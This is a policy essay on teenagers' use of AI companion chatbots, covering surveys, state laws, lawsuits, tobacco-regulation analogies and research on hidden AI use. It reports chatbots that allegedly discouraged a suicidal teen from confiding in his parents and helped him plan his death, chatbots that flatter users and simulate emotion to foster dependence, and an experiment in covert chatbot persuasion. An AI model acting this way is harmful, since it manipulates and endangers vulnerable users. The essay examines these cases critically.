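Surveys about companions give much higher numbers. CSBA's *Report explains how and why teens are using AI companions* summarises a 2025 survey in which 72 per cent of teenagers had tried one, 52 per cent used one at least a few times a month and 13 per cent used one daily. But the survey counted even ChatGPT as a companion when someone used it like a friend, and many teenagers who try a character once are just playing. *1 in 3 Teens Are Using AI Companions for Social Interaction* (Gallagher, 2025) highlights a more telling result from the same survey, that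 a third of teenagers had used companions for social interaction or relationships.

Many parents don't know whether their teenagers use chatbots. *Survey shows parents underestimate their teenagers’ use of AI chatbots* reports that 51 per cent of parents said their teenager used them, 18 per cent said theirs didn't, and more than a quarter were unsure. About 36 per cent of teenagers said they didn't use chatbots, so few parents can have been sure of the wrong answer, and most of the gap between parents' and teenagers' answers comes from parents who said they didn't know.

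Only four in ten parents had talked to their teenager about chatbots. In the Common Sense Media survey, nearly half of the children had never discussed AI safety with their parents. Three-quarters said their school had discussed what they could use AI for, but a little over half said it had taught them how to use it safely.

Parents can easily miss a child's chatbot use, because typing to a chatbot looks like texting a friend. Parents who are unsure about their own child's use can hardly know what other families do, so they have little basis for a descriptive norm. The state legislator who said that nobody drinks in pregnancy any more similarly had little basis for judging what other people did.

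### What parents do and what professionals advise

Parents' views on chatbots depend on what their teenagers use them for. In the Pew survey, 79 per cent of parents were comfortable with their teenager using one to search for information. Only 18 per cent were comfortable with their teenager using one for emotional support or advice, and 58 per cent were against it.

Forbidding AI companions is in one way easier than forbidding social media. A teenager without Instagram may miss the plans her friends are making, but she doesn't need a companion to take part in anything they do together. A family can therefore refuse companions without waiting for other families to pledge to do the same. The ban is hard to enforce, however, because a child can use many of them for free through a web browser.

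Other parents limit the hours, supervise, or use the chatbot with the child. Since September 2025, OpenAI has let parents link their ChatGPT account to a teenager's, set quiet hours, switch off the chatbot's memory and receive an alert if the company detects acute distress. Parents can't read the conversations, and a teenager can unlink the account, although the parent is then notified. Using a chatbot together works well when a seven-year-old has questions about dinosaurs and a parent can show how to check the answers, but less well when a 15-year-old wants to talk about a break-up.

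In a June 2025 advisory on AI and adolescents, the American Psychological Association asked companies to build in age-appropriate protections and warned that simulated relationships could displace real ones. In a second advisory that November, it said chatbots shouldn't replace care from a qualified professional. The American Academy of Pediatrics' five questions about media also apply to chatbots and AI companions, particularly those about how a child calms down and what the screen is crowding out.

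Common Sense Media says that nobody under 18 should use AI companions. CHC, a children's mental health organisation, reproduces a Common Sense Media statement backing legislation to ban them for minors. Gallagher, writing for the online safety group ConnectSafely, gives the milder advice to make teenagers aware of the privacy risks and encourage them to put in-person relationships first.

"No companions before 18" is the only one of these recommendations that a parent could pass on to another parent in one sentence. The psychologists' advice follows the evidence more closely but, like the paediatricians' latest guidance on screens, doesn't give families a simple rule.

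### Evidence of benefit and harm

The best-known evidence comes from individual deaths. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after forming an intense attachment to a Character.AI chatbot. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents allege that ChatGPT discouraged him from confiding in them and helped him plan his death.

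Such cases can show how a product behaved over months of conversation, because the transcripts survive. One transcript in which a chatbot tells a suicidal child to keep a secret is enough to show that a safeguard failed. But the cases can't show how common the danger is, or whether a child would have died without the chatbot.

Surveys cover many more children but can't separate cause from effect. Common Sense Media reports that children who use AI daily or weekly are more likely to feel lonely than those who use it rarely or never. Lonely children may seek out chatbots, chatbots may make children lonelier, or both. Among children who had discussed feelings or personal problems with AI, a quarter said they sometimes felt it understood them better than most people did.

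Ryan McBain and colleagues surveyed 1,058 Americans aged 12 to 21 and reported in 2025 that 13 per cent had asked a chatbot for advice when they felt sad, angry or nervous. Of those, 93 per cent found the advice helpful. But the survey didn't measure the quality of the advice, and a person can find advice helpful because it is flattering.

The experiments have mostly involved adults. Julian De Freitas and colleagues found that talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking to a person, at least briefly. A team from MIT and OpenAI randomly assigned 981 adults to different kinds of conversation with ChatGPT for four weeks. People who chose to use it more ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. The researchers assigned the kind of conversation but not the amount of use, so this result is a correlation too. Both findings could be right, since a chatbot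 that eases loneliness for an evening might still make a person less likely to call a friend.

Pilyoung Kim and colleagues ran one of the few experiments with younger adolescents. They showed 284 children aged 11 to 15, each paired with a parent, two versions of a chatbot's conversation with a teenager about a problem with friends. In one, the chatbot was warm and talked like a friend, and in the other it was informative and open about being a machine. The children more often preferred the friendly version and trusted it more, although they found both about equally helpful. Those who preferred it also reported more stress and anxiety and worse relationships with family and friends. So a friendly manner appeals most to the children regulators worry about most, and toning it down might not make a chatbot seem less useful. However, the children only read transcripts, and none of these experiments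 followed children who had used a companion for months.

The case for restricting companions is therefore precautionary, apart from the rules about suicide and sexual content, which hardly need a trial.

### Twelve state laws

By September 2026, twelve American states had passed laws on companion chatbots. According to *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026), the New York, California and Hawaii laws were in force and the other nine would take effect in 2027. The table compares the main duties that article describes.

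| Duty | States | Main differences |
|---|---|---|
| Tell users they are talking to AI | All 12 | Washington also requires companies to stop chatbots claiming to be human to any user |
| Detect signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refer the user to help | All 12 | Colorado, Georgia and Oregon require further steps when the signs are repeated or severe |
| Give minors extra protection | 10, all except New York and Rhode Island | Usually limits on sexual content, emotional manipulation and features that prolong use |
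| Stop chatbots posing as mental health professionals | Several | Colorado also covers dietitians, lawyers and other licensed professions |

Telling users that a chatbot isn't human is the easiest of these duties to meet and probably the least effective, because most teenagers who use a companion already know this. Similarly, most smokers knew about the risk of lung cancer by 1969.

Most protections for minors apply only when a company knows, or has reason to know, that a user is under 18, which gives companies a reason not to check ages too closely. Colorado and Georgia require companies to estimate users' ages, but Georgia does so only where this is proportionate to the risk of sexual content. Connecticut forbids a company from offering minors an AI companion if the company could reasonably foresee that the companion is capable of certain harmful interactions.

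California's legislature had passed a similar rule in 2025, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. According to a California Legislature analysis, Newsom called the interactions the rule targeted "abhorrent" but wanted a law that did not "effectively ban the use of the technology altogether".

### New York's list of unsafe features

New York's first law on AI companions required crisis referrals and regular reminders that the companion isn't human, but had no special rules for children. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a much stricter law on 28 October 2026, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) lists the twelve "unsafe" features that the new law prohibits for users under 18.

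Several of the features involve pretending to be a person. A chatbot may not suggest to a minor that it is human, alive or capable of emotion, or deceive the minor about whether it is a machine. It also may not claim to be the minor's friend, adviser or authority figure, offer personal opinions or make emotional appeals.

Other rules concern children's attachment to chatbots. A chatbot must not flatter children or ask unprompted questions about their feelings. It also must not use health or personal information that a child shared in an earlier session or more than twelve hours before. The attorney general can prohibit other features that simulate companionship.

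The law's other prohibitions are less controversial. They cover sexual content; output that promotes self-harm, disordered eating or drug abuse; encouragement to keep secrets or avoid help; and output that puts engagement ahead of safety.

Companies must treat every user as a minor until they have confirmed that the user is an adult. They may accept a user's claim to be under 18, but they can't rely on a user's claim to be an adult. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 for each violation and can ask a court to order a company to destroy data it obtained unlawfully.

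New York's law covers nearly any conversational chatbot, because its definition requires only "ongoing, adaptive responses". *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) quotes Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, who doubts that anyone can say "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". A history app in which a pupil interviews Abraham Lincoln seems to break the rule against posing as a human character. CCIA (2026), a technology industry group, argued that the bill would effectively eliminate tutoring that adapts to the pupil and could push teenagers towards unregulated foreign companion chatbots. It wanted the law to apply only up to age 13.

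CCIA exaggerates the threat to tutoring, since a chatbot can remember that a pupil struggles with fractions without claiming to be proud of her. But the rule about memory could do some harm because it makes no exception for safety. If a girl hints at self-harm on Monday and again on Thursday, the company is not allowed to use Monday's conversation to notice the pattern. Oregon, by contrast, requires extra intervention when a user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts.

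### California's risk assessments and audits

Newsom signed California's second AI companion law on 10 September 2026. Legislators named it Adam's Law after Adam Raine and passed it 39 to 0 in the Senate and 64 to 4 in the Assembly, according to the California State Senate's *A Victory for Children*. Companies must either determine each user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children (Eichen and Leong, 2026, *Adam's Law*). A company that keeps minors out avoids most of the law's other duties.

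From July 2027, New York law requires a company that lets children use its chatbots to assess the risks to them before it releases a new or substantially changed chatbot, and to take reasonable steps to reduce those risks. Xinhua's *New York signs law to protect children from AI chatbots* (2026) describes these assessments as annual, but the final law ties them to releases.

The statute, published by CalMatters (2026), also requires an outside audit. Chatbots already on the market must have their first by 1 January 2029 and another every two years, or sooner if a change increases the risk to children. The company pays the auditor but can't make payment depend on the result, and it must publish a summary of the audit. AI companies now release new models every few months, so children will have used many versions before the first auditor reports.

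The default settings may matter more. By default, a child's chatbot must not carry memories from one conversation to the next or send push notifications, and it must stop after an hour at a time or two hours a day. Only a parent can change these settings, and they stay on if no parent has linked an account. Most parental controls work only if a parent turns them on, so these defaults also protect children whose parents have never heard of them. But the two-hour limit applies to each company separately, so a child who reaches it can switch to another company's chatbot.

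California also requires "reasonable measures" to stop a chatbot from expressing romantic interest in a child, claiming to be conscious, encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support or flattering the child excessively. The requirement overlaps with New York's list but leaves more room for judgement. California's limit on memory exempts information needed for a child's safety, which avoids the problem with New York's rule.

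Under California's chatbot law, when a company determines that a threat of self-harm is credible and imminent, it may either notify a linked parent or connect the child directly to a crisis line. This choice is sensible because some parents are a danger to their children. News reports simplified the rule. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, wrote that companies must alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm.

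Harmed children and their parents can sue under the California law, whereas New York leaves enforcement to the attorney general. OpenAI still supported the California law, saying it combined strong protections with "continued access to useful AI tools". The company would lose far more from a ban on teenage users than from this law. The audits may also help it in court, as brewers expected warning labels to help them.

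### Bills in Congress

Congress had passed none of its bills on children and chatbots by June 2026, according to PYMNTS's *States Move Ahead with AI Safeguards for Minors* (2026). The Senate Judiciary Committee had unanimously approved the most prominent bill, the GUARD Act, in April, but the full Senate had not yet voted on it. As introduced, the bill would ban AI companions for minors and require companies to verify users' ages. The CHATBOT Act would instead require parental controls, and the KIDS Act package would stop chatbots from claiming to be licensed professionals. In late October, Levy still described Congress as doing little to regulate AI.

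### What the lawsuits may change

Sewell Setzer's mother sued Character.AI in 2024 over his suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of the case go ahead and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, which had licensed Character.AI's technology and hired its founders, agreed to settle with her and several other families on confidential terms. As a result, no jury decided whether a chatbot's maker is responsible for a user's suicide, and the settlement will not make company documents public the way the state tobacco cases did.

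Character.AI had already made a more important change in November 2025, when it stopped users under 18 from holding open-ended conversations with its characters. Its product was popular with teenagers, so by doing this the company came close to conceding that companions aren't for children. It made the change while the lawsuits were under way, before any court had ordered it to.

As part of its defense in the Raine case, OpenAI told the court that Adam had broken its terms of use by getting around safety measures, and that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. Blaming the customer, as tobacco companies also did, is much less persuasive when the customer is 16.

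On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes deception as the main charge. The states say OpenAI assured parents and the public that ChatGPT was safe despite knowing of dangers, and rated its app as suitable from age 12 or 13. They also accuse the company of using flattery and imitated human emotion to make users dependent, and of collecting children's data without proper consent. OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wanted to work with states on policies for the whole industry.

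A deception claim is easier to win than a claim about a death, because the states can focus on what OpenAI knew and what it told parents, without proving that ChatGPT caused a particular suicide. It also suits a time when parents are unsure what is normal. A parent who allowed ChatGPT because the app store listed it as suitable for a 12-year-old was relying on the company to tell them.

The states had already made this argument against Meta. In 2023 dozens of attorneys general accused the company of designing Instagram and Facebook to keep teenagers hooked, misleading the public about the risks and collecting data from children under 13. Meta settled with them in August 2026. Bernard and Hendrix think the settlement may have encouraged the suits against OpenAI, which repeat many of the same claims. A settlement doesn't establish that Instagram made anyone depressed, but when companies settle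 claims about features such as endless feeds, people find it easier to blame a teenager's late-night scrolling partly on the designer, and less on poor willpower or parenting. The suits against OpenAI could change how people see teenagers' chatbot use in the same way.

### Which norm is forming

Legislators have mostly chosen to require makers to design chatbots safely rather than ban children's use of them. Even New York's law, which IAPP summarizes as "banning companion chatbots for children" with certain features, lets a 13-year-old use a chatbot that behaves like a tool. A separate New York bill, which City & State New York (2026) reported in June, comes closer to a prohibition and would impose a five-year halt on sales of toys containing chatbots.

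Families seem to judge chatbots by their purpose. Most parents accept a chatbot that explains photosynthesis and object to one that comforts their child. New York's list turns roughly that distinction into law. If it works, a child could use the same app as everyone else, but it would not act as her close friend.

Many professionals recommend supervised use, but it is the least accurate of the three as a description of what happens. Parents can't supervise conversations they don't know about, and the surveys suggest that a large minority of parents are in this position. California's strict defaults are one way to deal with this, since they don't depend on parents paying attention.

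There would also be few people to enforce a norm against AI companions. Talking to a chatbot in bed, like drinking at home while pregnant, happens out of sight and bothers nobody nearby, so disapproval would mostly have to come from parents who ask about it. Friends might discourage it if having an AI boyfriend came to seem embarrassing, but that could teach the loneliest children to hide it.

Design rules have a larger role for chatbots than they had for cigarettes or alcohol, because a chatbot, unlike beer, can be made to work differently for children. For example, a company can prevent its chatbot from telling a 15-year-old that it loves her, but this works reliably only if the company knows her age. Under California's law, an app will usually receive the age entered when someone set up the phone, so a child using a parent's old phone may be treated as an adult.

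## Whether public health campaigns are a good precedent for AI

People who want stricter rules for AI often compare it to tobacco, while their opponents compare the worry about it to past scares over children's media. The tobacco comparison supports two proposals. One is to make AI companies prove their products are safe, as drug companies must. This works only if somebody can test whether a chatbot is safe. The other is to teach people to disapprove of certain uses of AI, as campaigners taught them to disapprove of smoking indoors. Disapproval works best if people can tell who is using a chatbot.

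### Recalling a chatbot

In *From Bans to Recalls*, the law professor Gaia Bernstein (2026) proposes regulating companion chatbots as a threat to public health. In the United States, a company must show that a new drug is safe and effective before selling it, but it can usually release a companion chatbot without testing it for harm. Regulators treat software as a medical device only if its maker intends a medical use. Bernstein wants them to classify products by their effect on health instead.

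Bernstein describes three kinds of harm. Some chatbots lack basic safeguards and have encouraged suicide or had sexual conversations with minors. Many companies also design chatbots to keep people talking by flattering them and simulating emotion. One chatbot's reply to a departing user began, "I exist solely for you, remember?" Finally, children learn to get along with people through arguments and embarrassing moments with friends, which chatbots may replace.

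Bernstein proposes requiring approval for new companion chatbots before launch and allowing recalls of those already in use. Companies would have to report harm to a regulator, along with figures such as how many hours people spend with a chatbot. If the reports showed a danger, the regulator could order the company to withdraw the product. The company could then fix it with a software update, as carmakers now fix some faults remotely, and bring it back once it met the safety standard.

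Most recalls of cars and medical devices are voluntary, and Bernstein argues that companies volunteer because they know a regulator could force them. A common standard would also solve a problem for AI companies, none of which wants to be the first to make its chatbot less engrossing and lose users to its rivals.

Bernstein doesn't oppose the proposed bans on AI companions for minors, which she argues already work as recalls because they take an unsafe design off the market for children and let the company return with a safer one. Her examples include the GUARD Act and the New York bill that became law in October. She prefers the word "recall" because "ban" sounds permanent and makes people worry about a nanny state. Drug companies can also fix problems and try again. More than a third of drug applications first get a letter listing deficiencies, and most companies that resubmit eventually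 win approval.

The new name fits some of these harms better than others. A company can remove the flattery and show a regulator the transcripts. Proving that its chatbot doesn't disrupt children's social development would be much harder and might take years of study. Until there is a quicker test, a recall on those grounds would amount to a ban. Car recalls also usually concern faults that no driver wanted, whereas a teenager may use a companion chatbot because it acts as though it loves him.

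Bernstein also overstates the evidence that chatbots damage health. She cites the Surgeon General's comparison of poor social connection with smoking fifteen cigarettes a day, but that comparison is about isolation, and researchers still dispute whether chatbots cause isolation. She notes that the time Americans aged 15 to 24 spent with friends fell from about 150 minutes a day in 2003 to 35 in 2024. The Surgeon General's figure for 2020, a pandemic year, was already 40, so companion chatbots can't explain most of the fall.

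Her argument about timing is better. She warns that if legislators wait, "new norms will have formed", and changing the product will hurt the people who depend on it. Adult users of the companion app Replika were very upset when updates altered their chatbot's personality. An early recall might also change norms with less stigma than anti-smoking campaigns did. Neighbours don't look down on a family whose car is recalled, because they blame the manufacturer.

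### AI companies and tobacco companies

In *We've been here before!*, the cognitive scientist Olivia Guest (2026) compares the companies rather than the products. She argues that firms have often lied to sell things and that AI firms are "knowingly misleading us". One of her examples is Philip Morris, which ran a ten-year "sound science" publicity campaign in the 1990s to create controversy over evidence that environmental toxins cause disease. She says technology companies also fund researchers and institutes, and that news coverage often leaves out the conflict of interest.

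Guest links to a critique of one such study, published in 2024, in which three per cent of students who used Replika said the chatbot had halted their suicidal thoughts. Bernstein cites the same study as evidence against her own position without mentioning any conflict of interest, so even critics of the industry can overlook such conflicts.

It makes sense to ask who paid for reassuring research, but a conflict of interest doesn't make a finding false. Guest's larger claim, that companies are deceiving people on purpose, needs evidence like the internal documents from the tobacco lawsuits, which showed what executives knew. Stan (2026), in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*, counted more than 20 pending suits against OpenAI in June, and similar documents may emerge if some go to trial.

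Tobacco and AI companies also differ in how openly they have acknowledged risks. Tobacco executives spent decades denying that cigarettes caused cancer, whereas in 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a statement that AI posed a risk of human extinction. But a company can acknowledge that risk and still say very little about how its chatbot affects lonely young teenagers.

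Guest recommends *Late Lessons from Early Warnings*, two volumes of case studies that the European Environment Agency published in 2001 and 2013. In many of the cases, governments had a warning decades before they acted. In 1898, a British factory inspector, Lucy Deane, reported the harm done by asbestos dust, but Britain didn't ban the last type until 1999. The second volume covers leaded petrol and the tobacco industry's manipulation of research on second-hand smoke.

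One objection is that the agency chose warnings that had proved right. Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner address this in the second volume by examining 88 alarms that critics had called false. They found only four in which governments had clearly regulated a risk that wasn't real. Most of the others concerned real risks, were still unsettled or had never led to regulation.

That count is good evidence against the view that precaution usually turns out to be needless. It is less helpful on AI companions, because the 88 alarms were about health and environmental hazards such as chemicals. If the count included alarms about radio dramas and comic books, a larger share would be false.

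### The case against copying old rules

Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, argues that each new technology triggers a legislative "reflex" to protect children, and that legislators are now applying to chatbots the rules that failed for social media. Ambrose works for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank whose funders include technology companies. Ambrose advises against age checks for all users, time limits, warning labels and a ban for all minors, and fears that nearly 100 state bills will produce a patchwork of laws that burdens companies without protecting children.

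Ambrose accepts that recent child suicides show a clear need for regulation. The report recommends parental controls, more research and measures for conversations about suicide. It also proposes a "child flag" that parents could switch on when they set up a device. The flag would signal to apps and websites that the user is a child, and adults wouldn't have to prove their age.

The complaint about copying has some support. Australia's age limit achieved little in its first months, and the American warning label on alcohol had a small effect that soon faded. The State News (2026) reports that two academics, Celeste Campos-Castillo and Linnea Laestadius, also see too little evidence for laws that make chatbots keep reminding users that they aren't talking to a human.

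The complaint about a reflex is weaker, because legislators' motives don't affect whether a product is dangerous. The child flag and parental controls that Ambrose proposes as alternatives do nothing for children whose parents don't turn them on.

ITIF's *Bans on AI Companions Hurt the Kids They Aim to Protect* (2025) adds that a ban would deprive young people of tutoring, social skills practice and support at any hour. But the article attributes that support to "safe AI companions", which Bernstein would allow. ITIF and Bernstein disagree over who should bear the risk until somebody knows which companions are safe. ITIF would leave companions on the market with targeted safeguards, while Bernstein would make companies prove theirs are safe first.

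### Large benefits, many uses and no single dose

AI is also far more useful than cigarettes. A country that gave up smoking would lose some pleasure and a good deal of tax revenue, while one that gave up AI would lose tools for translation, tutoring and research. This is a decisive objection to a campaign against AI in general, but few people are proposing one. A campaign could instead target particular uses of AI, as campaigns against drunk driving targeted one way of using cars.

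Chatbots have many uses, which makes their effects harder to study than those of cigarettes. Epidemiologists could ask patients how many cigarettes they smoked each day, and heavier smokers had more cancer. But an hour with a chatbot might be spent learning maths or having a romantic conversation. Suppose half the children in a study use a chatbot for maths and gain two points on a wellbeing scale, while the other half use it as a romantic partner and lose two points. A researcher who recorded only hours of use would find an average effect of zero, even though every child's score had changed. This is less of a problem for companion chatbots, which have a narrower range of uses.

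AI also changes faster than anyone can study its long-term effects. Doll and Hill could compare men who had smoked for decades, because cigarettes had changed slowly. A ten-year study of children who started using an AI companion in 2026 would measure the effects of software that had disappeared years before. Bernstein concludes that regulators must keep monitoring a chatbot after approving it.

Waiting for long-term studies before restricting AI would mean never restricting it, because companies replace the product every few months. Researchers can partly address this by studying features that persist across versions, such as memory or simulated affection. They can also run short trials, which would detect some harms but miss those that take years to appear.

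### Use that other people can't see

Everyone at a dinner table notices when a guest smokes, but a colleague reading a well-written report usually can't tell whether a chatbot drafted it, so the writer can use AI without telling anyone.

In 2025 Jessica Reif, Richard Larrick and Jack Soll published four experiments, with more than 4,400 participants, on how people judge colleagues who use AI. Some participants imagined using an AI tool at work and others imagined using ordinary software. Those who imagined using AI expected others to see them as lazier and less competent, and were less willing to tell their manager about it.

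People who worried that using AI at work would make them look bad were right. When participants read descriptions of employees, they rated those who got help from AI as lazier and less competent than those who got other help or none. In a hiring exercise, managers who didn't use AI themselves tended to avoid candidates who did, while managers who used it often preferred them. People also judged AI users less harshly when AI clearly suited the task.

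Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann reported 13 experiments the same year on how disclosing AI use affects trust. Students, for example, trusted a professor about 16 per cent less if the professor admitted using AI for grading. Softer wording, such as a note that a human had checked the work, didn't eliminate the loss of trust. Trust fell even further when somebody else exposed the AI use.

If exposure is worse than confession, it might seem safer to confess. But that depends on the chance of getting caught. Let *d* be the trust someone loses by disclosing AI use, *e* the larger amount they lose if exposed, and *p* the chance of exposure. Hiding it is the better bet whenever

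*p × e < d*

If people lose twice as much trust when they are caught hiding their AI use as when they disclose it, they lose less on average by hiding it as long as the chance of being caught is below one half. Many people will reasonably think the chance is much lower than that for an email or a school essay. A stronger norm against AI can lead more people to hide their use, because everyone who admits it loses more trust, while those who hide it lose trust only if someone finds out.

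The same disapproval can reduce AI use when an employer can see it. In *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), workers relied less on AI when their evaluator could see how much they used it. Some workers later ranked profiles of other workers and earned money for predicting who would do best. A worker who relied less on AI could rank above one whose accuracy was 10 percentage points higher.

These workers marked others down for using AI even though their own AI use had just been evaluated. The penalty may therefore not disappear as more people use AI, although in the hiring exercise, managers who used AI were more accepting of it.

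Some people will pay to punish AI users. *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants could spend their own money to reduce the earnings of people who had done a task with or without a language model. On average, they destroyed 36 per cent of the earnings of those who had relied entirely on the model. They also destroyed more of the earnings of people who only said they had used no AI than of people who verifiably hadn't. Once concealment is common, honest people have trouble proving they did their own work.

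Suspicion of AI use can do the most harm to people without an established reputation. *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission* (2026), a paper about freelancers, cites research in which evaluators penalised novices more heavily than established professionals for work that seemed AI-generated. New freelancers depend on clients' ratings, so a single client who wrongly suspects AI use can cost them income.

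Hidden use also distorts what people believe about one another. If most people in an office use AI secretly, each may think that their colleagues write everything themselves and would disapprove of anyone who didn't, a misperception called pluralistic ignorance.

A school or employer can make honesty less risky by saying which uses of AI it allows and not penalising people who report them. But in these experiments adults judged work, often by strangers, and pupils may respond differently to classmates and teachers.

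### Automated responses to a consultation

Unlike cigarettes, AI can also take part in the argument about what is acceptable. In October 2023 the British government consulted the public on its plans for a smoke-free generation and for reducing youth vaping. The University of Bath's *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation* (2026) reports Nason Maani and Anna Gilmore's finding that the health department had identified 90,835 of the 118,756 responses, or 76 per cent, as coming from bots.

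The department excluded the bot responses, nearly all of which opposed restrictions on disposable vapes. Of the 27,921 responses it accepted as genuine, 79.6 per cent supported the restrictions, and the ban went ahead. If officials had counted every response, 81.3 per cent would have appeared to oppose the restrictions.

Nobody has shown that AI did this, though newspaper readers may think so. Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026) notes that The Guardian supplied the word "AI" and that the researchers' paper doesn't specify what technology the sender used. The bots ticked boxes, almost always for the same three questions, and wrote nothing. A simple script could do that. The researchers couldn't verify the department's classification or find out who was responsible.

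The episode may not have been the first of its kind. The Washington Examiner's *FDA hit with bot-generated wave of fake comments on flavored vapor products* reported that a single bot had sent American regulators about 255,000 comments in four days. They opposed vaping, so automated campaigns can come from either side. Organised campaigns can also swamp a consultation without bots. In an earlier British consultation on plain cigarette packaging, 665,989 of 668,433 responses came from campaigns.

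Language models could make fake responses much harder to spot. The British form had a box for up to 300 words under most questions, and a chatbot could fill each box with a different story about a worried parent or a grateful ex-smoker. Someone could use such a false majority to create pluralistic ignorance on purpose.

Officials who become too suspicious could make the opposite mistake and dismiss real people. BuzzFeed News' *A Fight Over Vaping “Bots” Is Blazing While E-Cigarette Bans Loom* describes an analysis that attributed nearly 80 per cent of about 1.3 million tweets on e-cigarettes and tobacco to bots. Experts questioned its methods, and angry vapers replied under the hashtag #NotABot. A government can gauge public opinion better by surveying a random sample, which uninvited responses can't distort.

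### Can a chatbot change its users' minds?

A company could also try to influence people through the chatbot they already use. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested this with 3,160 American registered voters, who first spent four weeks getting used to a chatbot the researchers had built. The topic was universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone.

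For the next eight weeks, one group used a version of the chatbot with hidden instructions to argue against each person's view of the policy whenever it fitted the conversation. Everyone else used the ordinary version, and at the end some of them had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved support for a payment of $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point, a change statistically indistinguishable from zero. The researchers detected a small effect, 0.034 standard deviations, on a broader three-question scale. One open conversation moved support by 21 points, but they measured this right afterwards, when the arguments were fresh.

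The covert version had few chances to persuade people about basic income. It raised the subject in only about 3.4 per cent of conversations, and four in ten people never encountered it, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the site. When the subject did come up, the chatbot typically spent 54 words on it, compared with 212 in the open conversation. But this limited exposure doesn't fully explain the result, because people whose habits gave the chatbot more openings heard its arguments more than twice as often, yet their views shifted no more than other people's.

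Users also rated the covert version as slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. An AI company that tried to make AI companions seem normal by slipping remarks into unrelated conversations would probably achieve little and annoy its customers. However, training could make a model more persuasive than hidden instructions do, and the researchers didn't test that.

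Another part of the study is more worrying for norms about technology. The study paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot and randomly gave some of them a version told to present social media more positively. Those participants came away 0.17 standard deviations more favourable to it, and a difference of 0.10 remained three weeks later.

When a parent asks a chatbot whether a ten-year-old should have an AI friend, the chatbot doesn't have to raise the subject itself. But the company that trained it may have a financial interest in the answer. Velez and colleagues suggest that independent auditors ask chatbots the same questions over time and look for shifts in the answers. These audits could include questions about children and AI.
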